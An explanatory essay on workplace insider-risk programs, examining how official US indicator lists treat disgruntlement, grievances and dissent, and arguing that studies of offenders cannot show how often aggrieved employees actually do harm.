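# Disgruntlement and grievance as insider-threat indicators, and the employees they flag for dissent

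## What insider-risk programs are and how they work

An insider-risk program is the staff, rules and tools that an organization uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm from people who have, or used to have, legitimate access to its buildings, computers and secrets. US agencies that handle classified information and their cleared contractors must run one, and many other firms do so by choice. Some of the work is technical, such as noticing that an employee has copied thousands of files in a week. The rest involves watching how people behave, and official guidance treats resentment, complaints and conflict with managers as reasons to look more closely. But employees who openly object to what their organization does can show the same signs without intending any harm.

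Much of the field's vocabulary comes from CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has studied insiders since 2001. CERT's *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines an insider threat as "the potential for an individual who has or had authorized access" to an organization's essential assets to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally," in a way that "could negatively affect the organization." Because the definition requires only the potential for harm, a program may take an interest in someone who has done nothing. The definition also covers accidents, such as a clerk emailing customer records to the wrong address.

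Insider-risk programs distinguish theft of intellectual property, sabotage of computer systems, fraud, espionage, workplace violence and accidents, plus a looser category for misuse of authorized access. In one case, a research chemist who had accepted a job elsewhere spent his last four months going through his employer's servers, where he accessed more than 15,000 PDF files and 20,000 abstracts that contained trade secrets. In another, a computer support technician logged back in late on a weekend night, three months after leaving, changed the administrators' passwords, shut down nearly all the servers and deleted backup files. A bookkeeper used more than 70 company checks to pay almost $200,000 of her own expenses.

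CERT has collected over 3,000 incidents, in all of which the insider was convicted or found liable. The collection is therefore a good guide to how harm unfolds, but it doesn't include employees who behaved as these insiders did before their incidents and did no damage.

### How the programs arose

CERT's work began with a Secret Service study of insider computer crime in banking and finance, and its first book of recommendations, which were voluntary, followed in 2005. Mandatory rules came after WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, released classified US material in the summer of 2010. In *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks*, the White House traced its reforms directly to that breach, which led the National Security Staff to form a committee on how agencies handle classified information.

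President Barack Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) on October 7, 2011. The order requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to set up a program for detecting and preventing insider threats. It also created an Insider Threat Task Force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it one year to write binding minimum standards. The order forbids agencies' programs from seeking out disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

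In *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards*, Obama (2012) sent the standards to agency heads on November 21, 2012, about six weeks late. He named the dangers as espionage, violence against the government or the nation, and unauthorized disclosure of classified information. The *National Insider Threat Policy* defines insider threat more narrowly than CERT does, covering only harm to the security of the United States, but it lists leaking alongside espionage and terrorism.

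The policy became public only in mid-2013, after reporters at McClatchy Newspapers obtained it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists*, objected that grouping these people together let agencies use counterintelligence and counterterrorism specialists against suspected leakers. The staffing rules partly support this objection, since they require program personnel to train in counterintelligence, but they also require training in privacy and civil-liberties law.

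The model spread from there. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) draws on assessments of more than 97 departments and agencies against 26 minimum standards. A change to the government's industrial security manual, dated May 18, 2016, requires contractors to maintain programs consistent with the federal ones. The task force's future is less certain. Defense One, in *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025), reported that the intelligence director's office was considering cuts to the center that houses the task force, although the task force still lists training for 2026.

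Private companies without classified work have no such general duty, though federal bodies encourage them to set up programs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency, has offered a guide for any organization since 2020. It revised the guide on September 9, 2026, adding material on remote work, artificial intelligence and hostile departures, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. The cost of insider incidents is part of the case for a program. CISA cites research that put the average annualized cost at $17.4 million in 2024, up from $16.2 million a year earlier, according to Arries (2026) in *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance*.

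### How a program handles information about a person

Insider-risk programs rely on indicators, which are observable facts about a person that the program treats as raising the chance of harm, such as a large download at night, an unpaid debt or a demotion.

The most detailed information comes from user activity monitoring, software that records what an identified employee does on the organization's systems. On classified networks, federal requirements cover keystrokes, screenshots, the full content of email and chat, copies of files, and alerts that analysts can set for particular kinds of activity. Private firms can choose lighter monitoring.

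Personnel offices supply context about employees. The National Insider Threat Task Force lists performance reviews, disciplinary statements, mental health records and equal opportunity complaints among the records a program may find useful. Some personnel records help the employee, because a new assignment or a transfer may explain computer activity that looked strange.

Insider-risk programs also get information from coworkers. The 2012 standards require every cleared employee to take training on how to recognize and report a possible insider threat, within 30 days of starting and again each year. Coworkers' reports depend on what they find suspicious, unlike a computer log, which records events such as someone opening a document at 2 a.m.

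All of this information goes to a central office, which the task force calls a hub. Software there applies triggers, which are rules that raise an alert when the data match a pattern. An analyst then checks the information behind each alert, looks for an ordinary explanation and decides whether the matter meets the program's threshold for a preliminary inquiry.

What starts an inquiry depends on the type of harm. In the theft sequence that Gardner and colleagues describe, someone with access to trade secrets resigns, and the program reviews that person's online activity, especially in the 30 days before and after. In their sabotage sequence, a manager reports "behavioral issues" to human resources, which tells the program, and the program examines the employee's past and present online activity. A manager's view that an employee is difficult can therefore be enough to open that employee's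 records, even if nobody has seen anything odd on a computer.

Insider-risk programs keep their inquiries secret. Gardner and colleagues advise programs to hide an inquiry from its subject and, when they need one person's login records, to request those of a larger group so that nobody can guess who is under inquiry. Human resources may also draw up a watch list of staff whose logs deserve more attention. The secrecy is partly for the employee's benefit, since an accusation lingers even after the program has cleared someone, and it can ruin a career. But an employee who drew attention by complaining may therefore never learn of the inquiry and never get to explain.

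Cases that survive triage go to a team, typically with members from security, human resources, legal and information technology, and sometimes a behavioral scientist. The team carries out a threat assessment, judging case by case whether a person is moving toward a harmful act. A team can do this better than a lone analyst because different offices hold the relevant facts. Security may know about an employee's downloads, for example, while only human resources knows that the employee has just changed jobs. On January 28, 2026, CISA issued advice for critical infrastructure on assembling such teams. *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*, published by Inside Privacy, describes the advice as relevant to organizations well beyond that sector.

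The outcomes range widely:

- **No action.** The team finds an innocent explanation, or too little to go on, and closes the matter.
- **Help.** The program refers the person to an employee assistance office, for example. CISA wants a program to be "a mechanism to help individuals" and not a "gotcha" exercise, in words that the American Public Power Association quotes.
- **Restricted access.** The organization narrows what the person can reach, on its networks or in its buildings.
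- **Investigation.** Trained investigators take over. Federal programs refer suspected espionage to the FBI, under section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 1995.
- **Dismissal.** In the chemist's case, Gardner and colleagues thought a program could have recommended firing him at once and calling in law enforcement, or else watching him more closely while it went through earlier logs.

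### Disgruntlement, grievance, dissent, whistleblowing and leaking

Lists of indicators tend not to distinguish between these five things. The U.S. Department of Commerce, for instance, groups human resources complaints with demotions and poor performance ratings in its examples, though it adds that showing an indicator does not necessarily make someone a risk. The differences are easier to see in an invented example of a chemical plant with one unhappy engineer.

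Disgruntlement is what others perceive as a person's resentment or disappointment about their treatment at work. For example, colleagues may notice that an engineer has become curt in meetings after losing a promotion. A grievance is a specific wrong, real or perceived, that a person holds against an organization or someone in it. The same engineer would have a grievance if she believed her manager cut her bonus because she took maternity leave. She might file a complaint while remaining pleasant to everyone.

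Dissent is open disagreement with an organization's policy or conduct, and an employee can dissent without having been personally wronged. An engineer who got her promotion and bonus is still dissenting if she tells a staff meeting that the plant should stay shut until it has new relief valves.

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone in a position to act on it, as she would by sending the valve test results to the safety regulator. Such a report is a protected disclosure if its content and recipient qualify it for legal protection from retaliation. Leaking means passing confidential information to someone with no right to receive it. She would be leaking if she posted the plant's control-system designs online to prove her point, even if her motive was good. The task force's guide distinguishes the two by recipient, since a lawful disclosure goes to a person or body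 that the law allows to receive it.

Only the leak is an insider incident in itself. Programs take an interest in the engineer's mood, her complaint or her speech at the meeting because they predict that people who feel resentful or wronged are more likely to do harm later. That prediction may be right for some people, but a program's data seldom show which of the five applies. A complaint on file, a heated chat message and a colleague's remark that she seems angry would fit almost any of them, and she might have done several in the same month.

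Gardner and colleagues list interference with legitimate whistleblowing among the unintended harms an insider-risk program can do. They also warn that employees who come to see the program as an adversary may hide their behavior or stop reporting on coworkers, and the program then loses information it depends on. Mistakenly flagging dissenters is therefore a security problem as well as unfair to them.

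How often the indicators flag lawful dissent depends largely on the base rate, the share of a workforce that will commit a harmful act in a given period. If that share is tiny, even a fairly accurate indicator can have a low positive predictive value, meaning that most of the people it flags are false positives who would have done no harm. These false positives matter less if assessment teams can reliably tell dissenters from threats afterwards.

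AI companies have good reason to run insider-risk programs, because thieves and foreign governments would like to have their trained models. They also employ people to look for dangers in those models and to speak up about any they find.

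## What official indicator lists say about complaints, beliefs and conflict

Several US bodies publish lists of insider-threat indicators, including CISA, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal security standards. CERT gives similar advice in its guide. The lists overlap a good deal, and some are long; the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Insider Threat Program* puts the number of indicators at about 130. Many of the indicators are acts any employer would want to know about, such as loading unapproved software or trying to see secret files without clearance. All of these lists also include unhappiness, complaints or conflict.

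### Complaints and conflict at work

The Pentagon's security training center, the Center for Development of Security Excellence (CDSE), publishes one of the most detailed lists. Its *Insider Threat* job aid lists "Human Resources (HR) complaints" between reprimands and demotions, under the heading "Professional Lifecycle and Performance." The entry could refer to complaints made by an employee or about one. A manager accused of bullying would match it, and the colleagues who complained might too.

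The U.S. Department of Commerce uses the same heading and almost the same entry, and adds advice on interpreting it. The department notes that many of these events are routine, since not everyone gets the promotion, but that "when there is grievance, conflict, or unanticipated duress, such indicators deserve security concern." A grievance can therefore make an ordinary setback a security matter. An employee who contests a poor rating is of more interest than one who accepts it in silence, even though employers set up appeal procedures so that people can contest ratings.

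CISA's 2020 guide lists "litigiousness" as an indicator, along with disgruntlement over perceived injustice. A manager who has to answer an employee's one strong discrimination claim could call that employee litigious, though a habit of suing people may well reveal something about a person's temperament. The nearest entry in the CDSE job aid, being "subject to judgement in civil litigation," is narrower because it depends on a court's decision rather than someone's impression. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CISA's revised guide of September 2026 is still meant to help employees understand behavioral indicators, and CISA also has new resources on detecting risk early.

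NIST's wording reaches companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government data. Truyo's *AT.L2-3.2.3*, a compliance page that reproduces the NIST text, lists "inordinate, long-term job dissatisfaction" as a possible precursor of insider threat, alongside workplace violence and sexual harassment. The two adjectives exclude brief dissatisfaction, but they could still cover an engineer who has objected to the same unsafe practice for three years, since her dissatisfaction is long-term and her manager may well find it inordinate.

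The Army's version is broader. Ramsaran (2025), in *Army, CECOM emphasize vigilance during National Insider Threat Awareness Month*, lists the indicators that Ryan Perry, an Army operations security official, wants soldiers and civilian staff to notice. One is "expressing dissatisfaction or resentment toward supervisors, colleagues, assigned duties, or the chain of command." Most workers have done this at some point, but Perry adds the condition that the behavior should be part of a pattern.

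Private employers have begun to borrow the government's categories. The *Insider Risk Policy* (2026) of Trellix, a cybersecurity company, groups its indicators under seven headings that closely follow Commerce's. The company left out Commerce's headings on allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and outside activities, which make less sense for a private firm. It kept "Professional Lifecycle & Performance," where Commerce puts human resources complaints.

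### Statements about policy and loyalty

The Pentagon once taught its staff, almost explicitly, that dissent was a warning sign. It did so in an online course called the CyberAwareness Challenge, made by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). In the course's third round, as AlterNet (2013) described it, trainees judged how much of a threat various imaginary coworkers posed. One was Hema, an Indian-American woman who often visited family abroad, had money troubles and "speaks openly of unhappiness with U.S. foreign policy." The correct answer was "high threat." A Pentagon spokesman, in remarks that Salon (2013) reprinted, said that several million people had taken the training and that it had drawn one complaint.

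Steven Aftergood, a specialist in government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, objected that unhappiness with foreign policy is not a threat indicator, because it "could apply to most members of Congress." The Pentagon promised to update the training, and its spokesman accepted that behavior was a better sign of a threat than beliefs. A year later, HuffPost (2014) found that the training had renamed the character Hema as Helen and changed her visits to India to trips abroad. It still included her unhappiness with foreign policy, and trainees lost points if they failed to mark it.

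The 2014 edition also had a slide on Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba while working at the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the slide, Montes had spoken openly against US policy in Central America in an earlier government job. That is true, but it was little help in catching her. Scott Carmichael, the investigator who caught her, wrote in a book cited by HuffPost that many people in government and universities, and some members of Congress, shared her view of Cuba policy. Once at the agency, Montes avoided idle chatter. Aftergood concluded that trainees who look out for outspoken critics are likely to miss the most dangerous spies, because those spies hide their opinions. This is a good argument about professional espionage, but it is weaker for people who leak out of conviction, since they have less reason to hide what they think and may complain for months before they act.

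A November 2023 bulletin from the Pentagon's behavioral threat center groups spies with leakers. It puts Montes beside Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed surveillance by the National Security Agency, and Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst who leaked documents about drone strikes. The grouping has some basis, since all three disagreed with government policy and broke the law. But the indicator, "inflammatory comments or positions against organizational policies or leadership," is ambiguous. If "inflammatory" applies only to the comments, any position against a policy qualifies, however calmly the person puts it.

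DISA's later wording is narrower than the Hema slide's. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat* tells staff to report consistent statements that indicate "hostility or anger toward the United States and its policies," and the *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2022 Insider Threat* has the same line. Unhappiness alone or a single remark no longer counts. But the wording still includes "and its policies," so coworkers have to decide for themselves when a colleague who thinks a policy is disastrous is expressing anger rather than criticism.

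Trainees may now also learn that some disagreement is not an indicator. QuizFeast, an unofficial site where users share answers to military training quizzes, has a question about which of several options is not an early indicator of an insider threat. The answer given is "A reasonable disagreement with a US Government Policy." The site warns that its answers may be wrong or out of date, so this is weak evidence about what the Pentagon teaches. If the answer is accurate, the same opinion can be harmless or reportable depending on how reasonable a listener finds it. ND-ISAC's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026* page offers the current edition of the course.

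The lists differ in how closely they tie beliefs to violence. Commerce's entries on allegiance tie them closely, covering support for sabotage, espionage or terrorism, and sympathy with people who threaten or use violence for political ends or to get back at the government for perceived wrongs. They don't cover someone who holds a grudge against the government but has no interest in violence. CDSE's entry on "expressing ill-will towards USG [US government] or employing organization" has no such limit, so it covers a contractor's employee who is bitter about the contractor. CISA's 2020 guide includes ties to groups that oppose the organization's core values, which at an oil company could mean membership of a climate campaign.

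This suspicion of strong opinions is older than the current lists. Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat*, a government training text written after the Cold War, lists among the motives for spying an "arrogant belief that one knows better than the U.S. Government" what is good for the country. That is a plausible explanation of why some people became spies, but it is much less useful for finding the next one, because everyone who dissents from a policy believes they know better than the government on that point.

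### CERT's advice on disruptive behavior and negative workplace issues

CERT's guide is a set of recommended practices rather than a single list, and two of them cover the same subject. In Practice 4, on monitoring and responding to suspicious or disruptive behavior, Gardner and colleagues advise organizations to treat threats and boasts about malicious acts, "and other negative sentiments," as concerning behavior. Their example of a threat is someone remarking that he could come in and take everyone out. They don't give an example of the other negative sentiments or say how strong these must be to count. Employers may respond by reviewing the person's access to critical information and their logs.

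Solid cases support including threats and boasts in the lists. A network administrator at a visual technology company told coworkers that he had installed backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and planned to use them to harm the company. His coworkers had just watched a new supervisor fire several people and were too frightened to report the threat. After the company dismissed him, the administrator logged in through accounts he had created in his superiors' names, deleted crucial files and left a server inoperable. His announced plan was clearly not dissent, and if someone had reported it, an insider-threat program could have checked for the backdoors.

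In Practice 5, on negative issues in the work environment, Gardner and colleagues put much of the responsibility on employers. They trace disgruntlement to unevenly enforced rules, raises that never come and uncertainty about layoffs. They want staff to be able to discuss problems with managers or human resources without fear of reprisal. But in the checklist at the end of the practice, they recommend that organizations "enhance the monitoring of workforce members who have an impending or ongoing personnel issue." An employee who follows the advice and takes a dispute to human resources now has an ongoing personnel issue, which gives the employer a reason to watch her more closely. Gardner and colleagues do acknowledge that staff may be reluctant to confide in a manager in case it affects their employment.

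Practice 4 sets one firm limit on monitoring. An organization must not target someone's email or files simply because that person made a protected disclosure. It also should not monitor federal employees' communications with an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which receives their reports of wrongdoing. The limit doesn't cover an ordinary grievance about pay or a manager, or an argument about policy in a staff meeting.

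In one of CERT's cases, a formal complaint did come before the harm. A lead software engineer at a government agency learned that the agency planned to demote her, cut her pay and outsource her project. She filed a grievance, the agency denied it, and she resigned, taking the only known copy of the source code for a safety-related system. Investigators found it, encrypted, at her home. Monitoring everyone with a grievance might have caught her. Gardner and colleagues instead recommended clear rules for software development and a change management program that would have required her to submit the code to someone else. Those measures would also have protected the system against harm by an engineer with no grievance, or the loss of the code when a laptop broke.

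The same guide gives a good example of testing an indicator against its rate in the general population. An earlier CERT study found that 30% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had an arrest history, but about 30% of all US adults have been arrested by the age of 23. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that the correlation might mean nothing, and they call the use of arrest data scientifically questionable. They also describe disgruntlement as a recurring factor in sabotage and workplace violence, but the guide's practices on disgruntlement do not compare this with how common it is among everyone else.

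### Sorting the entries by what an employee has done

A reader can gauge how much lawful behavior a list covers by considering what someone would have to do to match each entry. The CDSE job aid is a good example because it is specific and current. DCSA, the Pentagon's security agency, still offers it among its awareness materials. Two of its nine headings, "Professional Lifecycle and Performance" and "Judgement, Character, and Psychological Conditions," have 26 entries between them.

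| What the entry describes | Count | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule or lying | 4 | Falsified hiring information; falsified data at work; past untruthfulness; unauthorized absence |
| Signs of intent to harm | 4 | Endorsing workplace violence; communicating extremist views; associating with extremist or terrorist groups; helping such a group |
| Moods, manners and mental health | 5 | Anti-social or compulsive behavior; mental instability; inpatient mental health care; an insanity plea; other psychiatric or psychological conditions |
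| Lawful or protected conduct | 4 | HR complaints; expressing ill will; leave of absence; a civil judgment |
| A decision or finding about the person | 9 | Declining ratings; poor ratings; reprimand; demotion; suspension; involuntary administrative leave; pending separation; negative account of earlier employment; failed polygraph |

Only eight of the 26 entries involve breaking a rule, lying or showing some sympathy with violence. Four placements are debatable. HR complaints would move to the first row if CDSE means complaints against the person. Ill will could go with moods because it is a feeling, but the entry requires someone to express it, and criticizing an employer is usually lawful. Extremist views are in the second row on the assumption that CDSE means views linked to violence, as Commerce does; otherwise, they are lawful opinions for most civilians. A pending separation may be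 a resignation, which is the employee's own choice. Depending on where these four entries go, the number of lawful or protected items ranges from two to six.

The largest group is the same either way. Its ratings, reprimands and suspensions record what managers decided about an employee. Managers often have good reason for these decisions, but one who wants to punish a critic would use the same measures, and each adds an entry to the critic's record. An engineer who objects to a shutdown schedule, gets a poor rating, complains to human resources about it and is put on administrative leave has matched three indicators in one dispute. Someone reading the file later could mistake them for three separate warnings.

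The rest of the job aid is more concrete. The headings on security incidents and technical activity have 29 entries, most of them violations of security rules, such as disabling antivirus software or sending data to a personal account. A dissenter who follows the rules would match few of these. The heading on foreign considerations is looser and includes voting in a foreign election.

### Whether the caveats change what people report

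Nearly all of these bodies warn against reading too much into an indicator. CISA's 2020 guide says that behavior matters more than motive, and that even all the indicators together do not prove someone is a threat. The November 2023 bulletin calls modest disgruntlement normal. CDSE notes that not everyone who shows its listed behaviors is doing something wrong. Perry told Ramsaran that arguments and performance problems aren't necessarily threats, but that someone trying to get around security controls is "a different story." Even Heuer thought that most people at some point face a serious setback, such as perceived injustice at work, and that stable people get over it.

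These warnings make it harder for a program to treat a match as proof, and they fit the gentler responses that official training describes, such as DISA's suggestion of counseling for people under stress. But CDSE and Commerce both weaken their warnings by immediately adding that most insider threats have shown at least one of the indicators. There are some 130 indicators, including a leave of absence, so most harmless employees have probably shown one too. DISA gives a more striking figure, that known US spies displayed behaviors of security concern 80% of the time, but it comes from a report on spies alone.

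The instructions to coworkers are much firmer than the caveats. CDSE's job aid states that "it is your responsibility to report these indicators" to a supervisor, security officer or insider threat program, and makes no exception for mild or isolated ones. DCSA (2026) requires contractors and their cleared employees to report any adverse information that could affect a colleague's eligibility for classified access or indicate a potential threat. CDSE's *Insider Threat Awareness* course opens with three real insiders whose coworkers had noticed suspicious behavior, though almost all of them said little about it. CISA's *Insider Threat 101 Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes a government expert: "Everybody is the insider threat team, not just the police or security personnel."

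The caveats about what a report proves change very little for a coworker, who isn't asked for proof. Graduate School USA's *Insider Threat Awareness Course* tells employees to report concerns and not try to judge the matter themselves, since assessment is the job of trained analysts. The training dwells on the harm that silence has done and barely mentions what a mistaken report does to the person reported, so a cautious employee who has heard a colleague rage about a policy will reasonably conclude that reporting it is the safe choice.

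A caveat would help more if it named things that people should not report. The quiz answer about reasonable disagreement does this, as does part of the Graduate School USA course, which mixes real indicators with items that nobody should report. The course also teaches the difference between an insider-threat report and a protected whistleblower disclosure, which the school says most off-the-shelf training skips. The school sells a competing product, so it has a reason to criticize other training, but neither DISA's 2024 text nor CDSE's job aid mentions whistleblowing.

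Analysts can make more use of the caveats because they are allowed to close a case. An analyst who applies Perry's distinction can look for attempts to get around security controls and drop the matter if there are none. But Perry also wants people to report when they see multiple indicators over time, DISA refers to consistent statements, and NIST refers to long-term dissatisfaction. These conditions screen out someone who loses their temper once, but they do much less to protect a dissenter whose employer hasn't fixed the problem, because she will keep raising it and fit the conditions more closely each time.

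## Why grievance is treated as a warning sign

Indicator lists include resentment and complaints because many past offenders felt wronged before they did any harm. Researchers have used the case files of spies and saboteurs to model how a trusted employee comes to attack an employer. If the models are right, a program that detects resentment early has time to step in. The files are evidence that grievances often come before attacks, but they are much weaker evidence that a person with a grievance is likely to attack, because they leave out employees who felt just as wronged and did no harm.

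### Models of how an employee turns hostile

One of the most widely used models is the critical path, which the clinical psychologist Eric Shaw developed with several colleagues. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes it for readers in security and intelligence work. The path starts with predispositions, weaknesses that a person brings to the job. These include a drinking problem or psychiatric disorder that affects judgment, trouble getting along with people, a history of breaking rules, and ties to criminals or foreign agents.

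Stressors such as a death in the family, a debt or a bad performance review then put pressure on those weaknesses. The person becomes disgruntled and starts to show what Shaw and Sellers call concerning behaviors, such as arguing with coworkers, skipping work or breaking security rules. The last step before the attack is a mistake by the organization, whose managers ignore the behavior, investigate it poorly, or fire the person so abruptly that the risk goes up.

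Shaw and Sellers apply the model to Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who gave WikiLeaks a huge amount of classified material in 2010. By their account, Manning joined the Army with long-standing psychological problems and connections to hackers, after a childhood of family breakup and bullying. In the Army she posted a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube and reacted violently to counseling about her performance. The Army demoted her, planned to discharge her and took away her weapon, but left her access to classified systems in place.

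In this model, a grievance alone isn't enough to lead someone to attack. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts," and that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever do. Shaw (2023), in *The Psychology of Insider Risk*, draws the path as a sideways triangle that narrows from start to end, because far more people have each risk factor than go on to attack. He adds that no single factor should make anyone a suspect. People also leave the path, for example by getting medical treatment, financial advice, or another job.

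The critical path improves on a plain list of indicators by treating the employer's conduct as part of the risk. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for using his position to monitor executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and after his capture he blamed the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

In CERT's model of sabotage, the employer plays a similar role, but the process starts with unmet expectations. An employee comes to count on something, such as a promotion or the freedom to run the network their own way, and then loses it or never gets it. The employee grows resentful and behaves worse. The employer responds with a reprimand or a demotion, which deepens the resentment, and the cycle repeats.

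Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, describe a case that fits this pattern. A system administrator had built a defense manufacturer's computer network by himself, and he grew angry as the company thrived and his own role shrank. He moved the manufacturing software onto a single server and intimidated a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. The company fired him for abusing his coworkers. A logic bomb, hidden code that does damage later, then deleted the last copy of the software. The company put its losses at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

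The team behind CERT's model included Pentagon researchers and Shaw himself. In *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage*, Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006) used system dynamics, which maps how factors raise or lower one another and looks for feedback loops. They worked from 30 sabotage cases with detailed enough files and nine espionage cases in which the spy had used computers. Where the files didn't explain someone's behavior, the team inferred a cause. It then checked the finished models against actual cases of sabotage and espionage. A good fit with those cases shows that a model describes offenders well, but not that it would exclude harmless employees. Band and colleagues call their models descriptive and say that predictive ones would need more data.

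CISA's version is simpler and puts grievance at the very beginning. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) sets out six stages:

1. Grievance and ideation, in which a person feels wronged and begins to think about an attack.
2. Preparation, which covers research, planning and gathering tools.
3. Exploration, which includes recruitment by someone else or a tipping point.
4. Experimentation, meaning surveillance and testing.
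5. Execution.
6. Escape.

According to CISA, malicious acts by insiders are rarely spontaneous and usually follow a deliberate decision. CISA's six stages describe how an attack unfolds when someone carries it through, but they are little help in predicting what an aggrieved person will do. The stages are supposed to cover any malicious incident, but they fit some offenses better than others. CISA's statement that a deep grievance "is often the first step" refers to intended violence. A bookkeeper who steals because she wants the money, for example, does not clearly fit stage one.

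### What the studies of offenders found

The most detailed figures on grievance come from a joint Secret Service and CERT study by Keeney and colleagues. They examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which an insider's main aim was to sabotage an organization or harm a particular person. They found the cases in news and court databases and Secret Service files. For each case, they worked backward from the damage to when the insider first had the idea, and answered several hundred questions about the person and the attack. They interviewed representatives of 25 companies and 39 law enforcement or prosecutors' offices, but only one insider.

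In the files, 85% of the insiders held a grievance before the incident. In 92% of those cases the grievance concerned work, so about 78% of all the insiders had a work-related grievance. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of incidents. A particular event or series of events triggered the insider's actions in 92% of cases. The most common trigger was losing the job (47%), followed by a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%).

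In some cases, the link between grievance and sabotage is hard to doubt. One company told a graphic artist it would suspend him for absenteeism. Later that day he got into its network from outside, deleted information and altered the website. He admitted to law enforcement that he did it out of anger over the suspension. In another case, a city government passed over an employee for finance director, and he deleted files from his own and a coworker's computers the day before the new director started.

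But the revenge figure is partly a result of how the researchers chose their cases. Keeney and colleagues left out incidents in which the insider mainly wanted money, or wanted to steal information or property. The remaining insiders had set out to do damage, and most people who set out to damage an employer are presumably angry with it. The 84% therefore applies to sabotage and can't be applied to insiders in general.

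Programs also have less information than the researchers had. Of the insiders studied, 85% held a grievance, but other people had perceived only 57% as disgruntled. At least a quarter of the insiders therefore had a grievance without seeming disgruntled to anyone, and the researchers knew of it only because they had investigated a crime. The 57% figure is more realistic for a program that has to rely on what coworkers and managers notice.

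When they attacked, 59% of the insiders had already left the organization. Of these, 48% had been fired, 38% had resigned and 7% had been laid off. Coworkers watching for signs of grievance in the office are unlikely to notice someone who grows resentful at home and logs in weeks after leaving. In 26% of cases, the insider could attack after leaving only because the employer had not disabled their access. Closing those accounts promptly would have removed that way in, regardless of how the person felt about leaving.

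Shaw and Sellers state that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems. In the figures from Keeney and colleagues, fired employees make up only about 28% of the insiders, or about 32% with layoffs included. The two numbers are too far apart to describe the same cases, and the lower one has a published breakdown.

CERT's collection of more than 3,000 incidents is far larger but less informative on this point. Gardner and colleagues list "disgruntled" as a concerning behavior in 57 incidents, second only to going to work for a competitor, at 89. (The 57 from the 2005 study is unrelated.) They don't state how many incidents they checked for disgruntlement. Their other charts cover between 1,179 and 1,515 incidents, but dividing 57 by one of those totals would not give a true rate, since a file with no mention of disgruntlement may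 only mean that nobody wrote it down. The same guide counts 375 incidents with a termination and 245 with a resignation, but those events leave a dated personnel record, while disgruntlement depends on someone's impression.

Research on spies suggests that resentment plays a smaller part in espionage than in sabotage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses, whose backgrounds and motives Herbig coded from published sources. Among the 67 who began in 1990 or later, money was a motive for 28%, down from 41% in the early Cold War and 45% in the 1980s. Divided loyalties (attachment to another country or cause) came second at 22%, and disgruntlement third, almost level with ingratiation (the wish to please someone).

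Other studies of spies give higher figures for trouble at work, though how much higher depends on what counts as trouble. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 92% of insiders had been through at least one negative event at work, such as a poor review, a stressful work environment or problems with other people, before they gave a foreign government protected information. Shaw's book cites a Pentagon review of 83 Defense Department personnel arrested between 1985 and 2017 for taking sensitive data. Of these, 20 (24%) had been through a stressful event at work, such as a demotion, the loss of a clearance or a refused request for leave.

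| Offenders | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders who gave information to a foreign government | At least one negative event at work beforehand | 92% |
| 49 saboteurs, 1996 to 2002 | A work-related grievance | About 78% |
| The same 49 saboteurs | Others saw the person as disgruntled | 57% |
| 83 Defense Department personnel who took sensitive data | A stressful event at work, such as a demotion | 24% |
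| 67 Americans who began spying in 1990 or later | Disgruntlement as a motive | No more than 22% |

The offenses differ, so some of the spread is real. But a gap this large, from nearly all spies having trouble at work in one study to only a quarter in another, is more likely due to a looser definition in the 2010 study. Almost anyone who has held a job for several years has had a disappointing review or a difficult colleague, so a definition that covers 92% of spies may cover nearly as many of their coworkers.

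### From offenders back to the workforce

The three main sources, the sabotage study, the espionage study and CERT's repository, all start with people who did harm. They can therefore be used to estimate what share of offenders had a grievance, but not what share of people with a grievance will offend. An insider-threat program needs the second figure, which may be very small.

To judge whether a grievance is a warning sign, researchers would have to know how common grievances are among harmless employees. Suppose that 85% of future saboteurs hold one. If 20% of harmless employees do too, finding a grievance multiplies the odds that someone is a future saboteur by 85/20, or a little more than four. If 60% of harmless employees hold one, the multiplier drops to about 1.4. If 85% do, a grievance doesn't change the odds. The findings of Keeney and colleagues would be the same in all three workplaces.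 The number of harmless people a program flags also depends on how rare sabotage is, which requires a separate calculation.

Nearly half of the attacks followed the loss of a job, so it may be more useful to compare saboteurs with other people who lost their jobs than with the whole workforce. Most of those other people probably felt wronged too. Grievance could be so common among the recently fired that it barely helps to identify saboteurs, even if it looks like a strong sign when they are compared with contented staff.

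Shaw and Sellers cite the 30% of saboteurs with prior arrests as evidence that a record of breaking rules predisposes people to insider attacks, but Gardner and colleagues doubted this evidence because US adults in general have a similar arrest rate. Nobody has made the same comparison for grievance in these studies, although grievance is probably more common than an arrest record.

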